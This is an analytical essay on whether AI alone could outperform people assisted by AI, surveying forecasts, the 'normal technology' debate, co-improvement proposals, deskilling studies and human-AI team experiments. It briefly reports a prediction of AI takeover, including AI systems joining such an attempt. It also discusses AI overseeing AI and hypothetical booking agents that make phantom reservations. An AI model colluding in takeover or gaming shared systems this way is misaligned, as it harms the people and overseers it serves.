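| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Larger groups of AI, or learning from the physical world | They supply new concepts for AI to work out |
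| Evaluation problem | Developers can't score work beyond the human level | Automated tests and open-ended goals | It becomes harder to tell which side is ahead |
| Deliberate slowdown | Governments or the public hold AI back | Economic and military competition | They may stay ahead while the limits last |

The abstraction barrier would help assisted people the most. If AI can't form new concepts but is excellent at working out their consequences, a physicist with AI will beat AI alone for as long as the barrier lasts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on the science known before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test of whether AI could come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had, and he said then that it could not. The barrier is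 still a hypothesis, and AI's success in mathematics is not strong evidence either way, since Genewein and colleagues class proofs of new theorems as mostly exploration within concepts that people provided.

### What the forecasts measure

Forecasters who give similar dates are often predicting different things. Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt in September 2025 that in another couple of years AI would plausibly make discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". He said this would start to feel like superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Some of AI's mathematical results from 2026 may already fit that description, depending on whether "cannot" means that nobody had made these discoveries or that nobody could have.

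*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines an "Automated Coder" as AI that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's November forecasts for two higher thresholds. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers "with no AIs". "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

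| Forecaster | Forecast | Threshold | Do the people in the comparison have AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind researchers, including co-founder Shane Legg, 2025 | Plausible by 2030 | "Powerful AI systems"; their plan covers AI at the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Not specified |
| Hassabis, 2025 | No date; not yet possible in 2025 | General relativity from what Einstein knew | No |
| Altman, September 2025 | "Very plausible" in a couple of years | Discoveries humans cannot make on their own | No |
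| Altman, February 2026 | "At some point" | Better than any executive at running a major company | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Not specified |

None of these forecasts is explicitly about people assisted by AI, but the last comes close. If AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, it is presumably also better at using AI. A company could then get better work by replacing the person who directs and checks the AI with another copy of the AI.

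This is probably the best argument for extending the claim from unaided people to assisted ones, but it has a gap. A worse reviewer can be more useful than a better one if her blind spots differ from those of whoever did the work. Suppose a copy of the AI catches 60% of the errors in other people's work but only 10% of those in its own, because it tends to repeat them. A person who catches 30% of errors of every kind would then check the AI's work better than the copy would. The gap closes if developers can build AI reviewers that make different mistakes from the AI they check.

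The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on one report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Most of their extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and one puts it in mid-2028. All their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

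Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is weak evidence about whether AI will master other fields, where useful data may be slow to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. He cites a survey in which OpenAI's median researcher would give up 40% of their team to use the best current AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2, whereas an Automated Coder would be worth more to the company than all of its engineers. The comparison is inexact because the researchers would still have had GPT-5.2 without the newer AI, but the 40% figure suggests that people were still contributing a great deal.

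Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. The AI Futures Project was also too optimistic at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, an estimate later revised to about 75%. This record is a reason to take predictions of rapid progress seriously, but the predictions were about AI's capabilities, so their accuracy doesn't show whether a person using AI will still add anything.

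The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon, with a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This prediction is indirectly about assisted people, because governments and companies would have AI of their own. AI systems that tried to take over would have to defeat them, unless the AI they relied on was part of the attempt.

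## The case that people using AI cannot meaningfully be surpassed

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think that AI is something people use, and that any forecast of it overtaking assisted people mistakenly treats the two as rivals. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, classes AI with electricity and the internet, which were very powerful but took decades to change the economy. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but reject the idea that this would make human labour superfluous.

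This case combines a claim about what "intelligence" means, which no test result could overturn, with a factual claim about how much room for improvement most tasks leave, which could turn out to be wrong.

### Power rather than intelligence

Kapoor and Narayanan begin by replacing intelligence with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They consider intelligence too poorly defined to measure on a single scale, especially across species, and they think power is what matters for AI's effects. For example, a bank's AI that judged loan applications better than any employee would still have little power if it couldn't move money, because it would change only what the staff chose to change on its advice.

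People owe their power mostly to knowledge and tools. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Kapoor and Narayanan say this makes modern humans, in a sense, "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology.

On this view, AI is one more tool, and human intelligence is special because people can use tools and "subsume other intelligences" into their own. Whatever an AI system can do therefore becomes something its user can do. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that it isn't useful to call AI more intelligent than the people who use it.

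This conclusion also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's approach to safety. They think capable AI could lead to disaster only if it gained power and people then lost control of it. Those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure that powerful AI will have good aims. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather keep capable AI from gaining power.

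The weakest step in the argument from tools is the one from tools in general to AI. A spear does nothing until someone throws it, so its power belongs entirely to the thrower. The newsletter writer oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (May 2026) that AI systems already use tools. She expects them to absorb other intelligences more literally than a person can, and to hire both people and other AI systems. If people get the credit for the AI they use, then an AI that hires a courier should get the credit for the courier, and the argument from tools gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

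Oliviahelens also asks how people developed technology, if not through intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that human brains stayed much the same while human power grew enormously, so brains alone can't explain the growth. But an AI that invented tools much faster than people do would matter even by their own measure.

### True by construction

The best-known complaint about the argument is that it is, in Oliviahelens's words, "approximately true by construction", because its unit is the person plus the AI, so every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the person.

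The claim that people using AI cannot be surpassed can hold even where the people contribute nothing, as in chess. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, and that a person teamed with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. Deferring is enough for a tie, so AI still does no better than a person using it. The claim could therefore be true of legal work, for example, even if lawyers had nothing to contribute.

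Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, makes another objection to the argument in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He borrows a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The joke is that size has many dimensions, so nobody can say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and that a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train alone. Alexander replies that such puzzles matter only in close cases and that a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a human. He adds that Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, even if there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Einstein.

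A person using very capable AI is like the person on the train. If she weighs 75 kilograms and the train weighs 400 tonnes, she adds about 0.02% to the total. Together they outweigh the train alone, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether she is needed. An employer needs to know how much better the person and the AI do together than the AI does alone, and the conceptual argument shows only that the difference needn't be negative.

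Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar concession about their broader thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They argue that AI brings benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, which leaves people many opportunities to shape the results. They call this a very weak claim and note that many readers find it almost tautological, but they think it needs stating because it conflicts with the worldview of people who expect superintelligence.

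### Tasks that speed doesn't decide

The factual argument is more informative because it could be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that people are slow and think this is why computers dominate chess. But most work requires neither long chains of rapid calculation nor instant reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole system. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore expect AI to greatly outperform people in "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks".

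The claim that people using AI cannot meaningfully be surpassed is plausible for the quality of a single piece of work. A forecast of next month's election is no better for taking one second instead of a week. But speed matters to an insurer that needs 10,000 forecasts by Friday, so slowness can make people uncompetitive even at tasks they do well.

AI has also beaten people by large margins at tasks that don't depend on speed. Oliviahelens gives the example of predicting the shapes of proteins, where by her account researchers had stalled at about 40% accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90%. They were already using computers, so AlphaFold beat people assisted by weaker software. This example shows that people can be far from the limit of what is possible without knowing it, but one example doesn't refute a claim about "relatively few" tasks, particularly as Kapoor and Narayanan don't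 say how many that is.

### Tasks that chance limits

Kapoor and Narayanan think people are already close to the best that anyone could do in many other tasks. Some error is "irreducible" because it comes from chance in the events themselves, so no amount of intelligence can remove it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan compares a surprising number of tasks to weather forecasting. Chaos makes a precise forecast a year ahead all but impossible, even for a superintelligence.

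Forecasting allows an exact version of the idea. A common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, then on average

score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster controls only the second part. In a set of elections that the leading candidate has a 70% chance of winning, the first part is 0.21. A team that says 60% every time will average 0.22. A perfect AI will do better, averaging 0.21, but few people would notice the difference.

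The limit can move, however, because the "true chance" depends on what can be known beforehand. Perhaps better polls would show that the leader has a 90% chance in half of these elections and a 50% chance in the rest. A perfect forecaster with those polls would average 0.17. In this example, better information improves the score by 0.04, four times as much as perfect judgement did. So even if trained people already judge evidence almost perfectly, AI could still beat them by finding evidence they don't have. Much would then depend on whether they could use the same AI to find it.

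### The two predictions

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They expect this to hold particularly for teams and for people who have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Both predictions are stronger than the rest of the case requires. They are about how AI compares with trained people who have at most simple tools, and AI could soundly beat those people without beating people who use that same AI.

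| Claim | AI is compared with | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI isn't more intelligent in any useful sense | People using AI | No result, if people may submit the AI's work unchanged |
| Few real-world mental tasks are like chess | People, with tools unspecified | Very large AI leads at many ordinary tasks |
| AI won't meaningfully outperform people at geopolitical forecasting | Trained people, particularly teams with simple tools | A clear AI lead over such teams |
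| AI won't meaningfully outperform people at persuasion against self-interest | Trained people, particularly teams with simple tools | A clear AI lead when being persuaded is costly |

The condition about self-interest disqualifies much of the evidence on persuasion. Kapoor and Narayanan criticise a set of tests in which some participants only reported whether they believed a claim, and others risked at most a £20 bonus that would go to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so these tests don't show whether AI could talk someone into something dangerous. Neither does the debate experiment that oliviahelens cites, in which the language model GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people were. She also mentions suicides linked to chatbots, which do involve terrible harm, but those cases include no comparison with a trained human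 persuader.

The word "meaningfully" is also open to dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they don't know how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. If an AI won people over by patiently talking to them every day for a year, that might refute their claim or count as an exception to it. On forecasting, oliviahelens reported in May 2026 that AI still trailed the best human forecasters but was on course to catch up by mid-2027.

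### Why the limit should be at the human level

Alexander agrees that irreducible error exists and that forecasting is a well-chosen example, but he sees no reason why the limit should lie at human performance. The fastest human can run about 25 miles an hour, which is far below the physical limit, the speed of light. There is also no single human level, since the best person in a city of a million will usually outdo the best in a village of 100.

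Forecasting has improved repeatedly. Alexander thinks that someone looking for its upper limit in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified), and in 2020 to teams of superforecasters. Evolution didn't select prehistoric people for making accurate probability forecasts, so it would be a coincidence if their descendants could forecast as well as anything can.

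In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this criticism mostly addresses claims they did not make. They had rejected the idea that biology sets the limits of human ability, and forecasting has historically improved through better training and tools. Nor did they mean that irreducible error is fixed, since better polling lowers it. AI can lower it further and can improve both sides of the comparison. They hypothesize only that forecasting, unlike chess, involves fairly simple calculations, so well-trained teams with simple tools can get nearly all the accuracy that the available data allow.

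Alexander's examples do fit the guide's account of human ability. But they also show that people are bad at recognising when they have reached a limit, and the guide offers no independent way to tell. The reply also makes the prediction harder to test. If every advance in AI counts as an improvement in the human team's tools, the prediction becomes as safe as the claim about chess. It remains a real prediction only if the team's tools stay simple, as the original wording suggests.

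The two camps disagree less about the near future. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025), who come from both camps, agree that AI will mostly act as a normal tool until strong AGI arrives, if it does. They expect AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

### Uneven abilities on a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a separate objection to the idea of AI passing people. They challenge the assumption that AI moves along a line from subhuman to human-level to superhuman. They argue that AI is more likely to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. Even within one subject, such an intelligence can combine brilliant insight with errors that few people would make.

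They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Turning this into one number would require a list of all the goals and environments, with a weight for each, and no choice of weights is better than all the others. An invented example shows how much depends on the choice:

| | Drafting contracts | Interviewing clients | Average with 90% weight on drafting | Average with equal weights |
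|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95 | 40 | 89.5 | 67.5 |
| Lawyer with AI | 90 | 80 | 89 | 85 |

AI has narrowly surpassed the assisted lawyer on the first weighting but is far behind on the second. Neither weighting is correct in general. The choice is easier for a particular law firm, because the mix of drafting and interviews its clients pay for determines the weights. The objection is therefore a bigger problem for announcements that superintelligence has arrived than for decisions about whom to employ.

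The argument also fails if AI alone becomes better at every task, since AI then comes out ahead however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom's definitions avoid a single scale to some extent by requiring superiority in practically every field. Oliviahelens makes the related point that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow some rankings, such as a person above a mouse.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that an absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, nor does a high score on an IQ test prove that it has broad abilities. Their argument doesn't show that people with AI will stay ahead in general, but it suggests that people could keep adding something for a long time wherever AI makes strange mistakes that a person can learn to spot.

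### The work that would remain

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, before which most jobs involved manual labour. Factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring and programming machines, checking quality and responding to breakdowns. Even a truck driver's job includes securing loads, inspecting the vehicle and dealing with customers, tasks that the scholar Karen Levy expects to be much harder to automate than motorway driving.

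Telling AI what to do takes more effort than it might seem. A hotel that orders a booking system has to decide who can cancel, when guests get refunds and what happens if two people book the last room at once. Companies that outsource software often find that these decisions make up a surprisingly large part of the work.

Kapoor and Narayanan think people can control AI without approving everything it does. In most cases, they think, a person who has to approve every action will either start approving without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, automatic shutdowns, limits on what the AI can access, and actions that people can reverse. They expect market forces to encourage these controls, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business.

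Oliviahelens doubts that the market will help so much. AI companies are racing one another and may accept errors to move faster, and a single failure could be catastrophic. Another difficulty is that Kapoor and Narayanan's own list of promising methods includes AI that judges whether proposed actions are safe, and simple, reliable AI systems that oversee more capable ones. The better these work, the fewer people a company needs for control. AI will certainly need supervision, but people may not supply most of it.

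In his keynote, Narayanan uses software engineering as an example. Engineers decide what to build, then write and debug the code, and then deliver the result, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. AI speeds up the coding, but coding was only about a third of the job. Even if coding took no time, a three-month project would still take two months, so the work would go only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan compares the engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

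Cranes, however, have never been able to choose where to put the load. The limit of 1.5 applies only while people keep doing the other two-thirds of the job. Narayanan expects them to, because AI is much better at tasks where it can check the result, for example by running code, than at tasks that call for judgement. That describes AI in 2026, not a limit on all tools, and better AI could make it untrue.

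### From a definition to a race

The 2025 essay said that AI isn't more intelligent than people using it in any useful sense, but by July 2026 Narayanan was describing "a race" between AI-augmented people and AI acting alone. The keynote says that people can ensure they win it. This is a bolder and better claim, because one side of a race loses, and if AI alone could win, there must be some useful sense in which it could be ahead.

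In the new version, Narayanan also says that the framework holds unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself, and he allows that people might be unable to stay ahead in some distant future. The guide had already conceded in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Even if it does, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect superintelligence to follow, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the computer. New medical treatments, for example, need clinical trials that often involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. These delays also make it easier for a scientist using AI to keep up with AI alone, because both face them.

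Refusing to let AI compete would help people win. Narayanan calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies "already dystopian", whether or not the AI has good aims, and wants laws and politics to prevent it. He may be closer to his opponents on what AI will be able to do. One participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads him as expecting steady, gradual progress to AI that could run a whole company without human input. Narayanan's argument that AI shouldn't run companies is compatible with Altman's prediction that it will do so better than any chief executive.

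The guide calls the framework "as much a prescription as a prediction". The prescription can be followed even if AI is better than people at running companies. It requires voters and governments to keep people in charge even where AI alone would earn more, and even when a rival company or country does not.

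## The case for building AI that raises people along with it

Narayanan wants laws that keep people in charge of companies even if AI could run them better. Other writers think the important choice comes earlier, when developers decide what kind of AI to build. AI that works with people could make them more capable as it improves, but AI that works in their place does not. Most of these writers accept that AI may eventually overtake people, but they think developers can influence how soon this happens and how much people lose as a result.

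### A colleague, a tool or a substitute

The idea is almost as old as computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and computers working closely together would "think as no human brain has ever thought". According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, Licklider wanted people to set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine work. The engineer Douglas Engelbart gave the person more control. His 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect* treated the computer as one part of a system that also included its user's language, methods and training. Tong says a 60-year argument about whether computers should be teammates or tools began with these two men.

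Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it quite possible that machines would in time outdo the brain at most of its functions. He allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, based on an estimate that machines alone would do little important thinking before 1980, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the case in terms of workers' power in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into this kind of imitation. The better a machine can substitute for workers, the less their employer loses if they leave, and the less they can demand. The trap is that they also lose political influence, which makes it hard for them to change the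 situation. When AI augments workers instead, their employer still needs them, so they can insist on a share of the value it adds.

Suppose an insurance adjuster settles 10 claims a day. If AI can do the same work alone for $100 a day, the insurer has no reason to pay her more than that. If AI instead helps her settle 20 but can't settle any without her, the insurer loses 20 claims a day when she quits. The insurer still needs adjusters in that case, but she may not get a raise and could lose her job, because another adjuster could use the same AI and the insurer may now need only half as many.

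Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, from herding sheep to making pots, they would have had a lot of leisure but no antibiotics. This is a good argument against using AI to copy existing jobs, but it is weaker against AI that could discover an antibiotic by itself, since that AI would create something new without augmenting anyone.

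His distinction is also easier to apply to a microscope, which can only help a biologist, than to a language model. The same model can correct a paragraph of her paper or write the whole paper, depending on the instruction. So whoever pays for the model often has more say than its developer in whether it augments or replaces her.

### Co-superintelligence

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, apply the idea to AI research itself in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to pursue "co-improvement", in which researchers and AI do the research together and make each other more capable, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself with no human involved. They call the result "co-superintelligence", in which AI helps people reach abilities beyond those they have now.

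Researchers and AI would share every stage of the work: choosing problems, designing tests to measure progress, suggesting methods, planning and running experiments, and studying the failures before starting again. They would also work out safety methods and the values an AI should follow. In larger groups, AI would collect people's views, structure their debates and look for points of agreement. Current models can already do some of this, but only as a by-product of their general ability. Weston and Foerster want benchmarks and training data for collaboration itself, and point out that AI became better at coding after developers focused heavily on it.

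They expect this to be faster than self-improvement because the big advances in AI have usually combined new data with a new method. Image recognition, for example, improved sharply when researchers trained a network called AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Finding such combinations took people a lot of effort and many dead ends. AI can't yet find them alone, but its strengths differ from those of researchers, so researchers and AI working together should find the next one sooner.

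That amounts to a prediction of synergy in AI research, and Weston and Foerster offer no experiment to support it. Any synergy would also be temporary. They write that AI will outpace people in more and more respects and "in the long run will surpass humans in all task metrics". As that happens, researchers will have less and less to add.

The safety argument may last longer. An AI told to "solve AI" might adopt a version of that goal that ignores what people need, and if it works alone, people have little chance to notice. Researchers who take part in every round can correct the direction each time. Weston and Foerster also think that some harms come from AI being too weak. Jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, work partly because the model doesn't recognise them, and AI could help researchers fix this. All of this requires researchers to understand the experiments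 they approve. Otherwise, they are in the same position as the engineer with 3,000 pages of power station designs.

Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement, if it succeeds, to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, the same outcome as the route they reject. Yet they want people always to be "a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of economic and scientific decisions. If AI does better at every task, people can be necessary only because a rule requires them, as a notary is for the sale of a house. The proposal may also shorten the period in which researchers are useful. Detailed records of researchers and AI solving problems together would help train better collaborators, but a developer could use the same records to train AI to do the researchers' part.

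### Personal, humanist and symbiotic

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had used "superintelligence" differently a few months earlier. His July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence* promised everyone an AI that knows them well, understands their goals and helps achieve them, perhaps through glasses that see and hear what the wearer does. He contrasted this with the aim of unnamed rivals who, he wrote, want to automate all valuable work centrally and have humanity live on "a dole of its output". He also wrote that Meta had seen glimpses of its systems improving themselves, which he took as a sign that superintelligence was in sight, but by December two Meta researchers were calling self-improvement "fraught with danger".

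Zuckerberg's promise is about who directs superintelligence, and it could be kept even if AI surpasses everyone who uses it. For example, an AI might start a business for its owner and need nothing from her except that she wants one. She would keep any profits, but her own abilities might not improve.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025 as very advanced AI that always serves people. He wants systems that work on particular problems within set limits, and he rejects an unbounded AI with a high degree of autonomy. These deliberate limits bring his vision closest of the three companies' to ruling out AI that surpasses assisted people, but they don't cap how capable a system can become within a single field. One of his main examples is medicine, where a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of difficult published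 cases and practising doctors about 20%. The doctors worked without search engines, colleagues or AI, so the result doesn't show whether the system would outperform doctors assisted by AI. A system that outperformed even the doctors who used it could still meet Suleyman's description, as long as people controlled it.

Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. People would have to learn to "orchestrate, govern, and live within" networks of AI agents and other people. The essay appeared on the site of the DeepMind Institute, which researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started. The institute's essays do not represent Google's official view.

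Two of the three had already criticized the usual picture of superintelligence in March. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) called the idea of one gigantic mind that improves itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". According to a summary written for economists, also titled *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, they think earlier leaps in intelligence, such as writing and printing, came from new ways of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. They expect people to move in and out of groups of people and AIs many times a day, with one person directing many agents or one AI serving many people. They think it is a mistake to ask whether AI is smarter than humans, because human intelligence was already collective.

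The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans live symbiotically with AI?* reports on a September 2026 workshop about symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms merge into a new one, as when simple cells took in other cells and became complex ones. Google partly funded the workshop, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas helped to organise it. Evans said that AI might, in some sense, become "part of us". If people and AI merged as completely as those cells did, there would be no assisted person to compare with AI alone.

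The precedent is mixed for the partner that gets absorbed. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that another cell took in. They are still indispensable after more than a billion years, but they have lost most of their genes and can't live outside the cell.

People in a symbiotic network might be dispensable. Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, reports the DeepMind Institute essay's claim that performance doesn't depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. If so, a network could replace its people one role at a time without performing worse. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, agrees about the quality of the work but insists that a named person must still answer for the system.

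| Term | What it promises | What people do | Whether AI may surpass assisted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-superintelligence (Weston and Foerster, 2025) | Faster, safer AI research that makes people more capable too | Share every stage of the research | Expected eventually, at least for people in general |
| Personal superintelligence (Zuckerberg, 2025) | An AI for everyone that serves its user's goals | Choose the goals | Not addressed |
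| Humanist superintelligence (Suleyman, 2025) | Expert AI for particular problems | Set limits and keep control | Possible within a field, but not with unlimited autonomy |
| Symbiotic intelligence (Bratton and colleagues, 2026) | Networks that outperform any single model | Orchestrate, govern and fill some of the roles | Possible in any role |

### Removing the person who slows the work

Competition could defeat all four plans, because a company that removes people who slow the work gains an advantage over one that keeps them. Weston and Foerster can reply that, for now, people make AI research faster. If they are right, companies will keep their researchers without any persuasion. But once AI alone is faster, speed will become a reason to let the researchers go, and safety will be the only remaining argument for keeping them.

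Another reply is that people can stay in control without taking over steps from the machine. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose work Tong describes, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. In a digital camera, software measures the light and steadies the image, while the photographer still decides what picture to take and hardly slows the camera down. She can also see at a glance whether the picture is any good, but a manager can't judge a year of automated research that quickly. Shneiderman's approach should therefore work best where people can judge results quickly.

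Companies might also gain less than they expect from AI that acts alone. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine three competing AI systems that book restaurant tables in San Francisco. Each learns to make phantom bookings to secure seats for its own users, and the restaurants' AI responds by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, even though every system did what its designers asked. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that developers should plan for how others will respond and build human agency into the structure of their systems. But their example is a better argument for common rules than for voluntary restraint, because if only one booking company gave up phantom bookings, it would lose tables to the other two.

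A company can also keep its staff and still waste what they know. Neely's *Centaur or reverse centaur (Asterisk)* (2026) borrows a distinction from the writer Cory Doctorow. A centaur is a person whose abilities a machine extends, and a reverse centaur is a person who serves the machine by checking its output and fixing its mistakes. Neely believes that many companies promise to make their staff centaurs but make them reverse centaurs instead, although he offers no figures. This matters for the next objection because a reverse centaur, unlike a centaur, mostly stops practising her skill.

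### Losing the skills that made people useful

Trivedi and colleagues describe how this might happen in radiology. Junior doctors learn to read scans with the AI's marks already on them, and senior doctors get out of practice. Both catch fewer of the errors that the AI misses. The AI then learns from their confirmations, some of which label its mistakes as correct. The case is hypothetical, but there is some evidence for its first step.

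Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They looked only at colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

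The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop. It had no comparison group of clinics without AI. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled over the period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months is also a very short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn.

If the effect is real, it will distort the usual measure of how much AI helps. The contract reviewer in the earlier example finds 60 errors alone and 74 with AI, an augmentation of 14. If, after a year of relying on the AI, she finds only 50 alone and 70 with it, augmentation has risen to 20, although she is worse at the job both with the AI and without it. An employer who tracked only augmentation would conclude that the AI was becoming more valuable. Weston and Foerster's plan could miss a similar problem, because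 they propose benchmarks for how well AI collaborates but none for how much the researchers learn.

Losing a skill matters little if the AI is always available and nearly always right. Few people mind being slow at long division, because they have calculators. The argument is weaker for a doctor whose remaining value lies in noticing what the AI has missed, since that is close to the skill she would be losing. Tong counts gradual loss of skill among the reasons why people and AI do badly together, and hopes that AI will become a component of its user's own thinking. The doctor would then have no separate skill to protect, but she would depend completely on whoever supplies the component.

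A more hopeful reply is that the design of the assistant can prevent the loss. Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics with one of two assistants or with neither. Both assistants ran on GPT-4. One worked like an ordinary chatbot, while the other had instructions to withhold the answer and give hints that teachers had helped to prepare.

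| | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutor that gives hints | 127% better | About the same |

This is the best evidence here that the design of an AI tool makes a difference, because the model was the same and only the instructions and teaching material changed. The students were learning a skill rather than maintaining one, so the result may not apply to experienced doctors. The tutor prevented the harm, but students who had used it did no better in the exam than students who had practised with a textbook and their notes. Students can also get answers from an ordinary chatbot at home, so the tutor protects them only if they or their schools prefer the slower way of working.

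## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

In most experiments where AI alone does better than a person alone, adding the person makes the AI's result worse. In the same experiments, the person usually does much better with AI than without it.

### Two meta-analyses

The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together, so the researchers could calculate both augmentation, the gain over the person alone, and synergy, the gain over whichever of the two is better alone.

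The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices, so the raw scores weren't comparable. Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result into a standard unit called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. The full formula also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If contract reviewers find 60 errors on average without AI and 65 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reviewer with AI does better than about 69% of reviewers without it.

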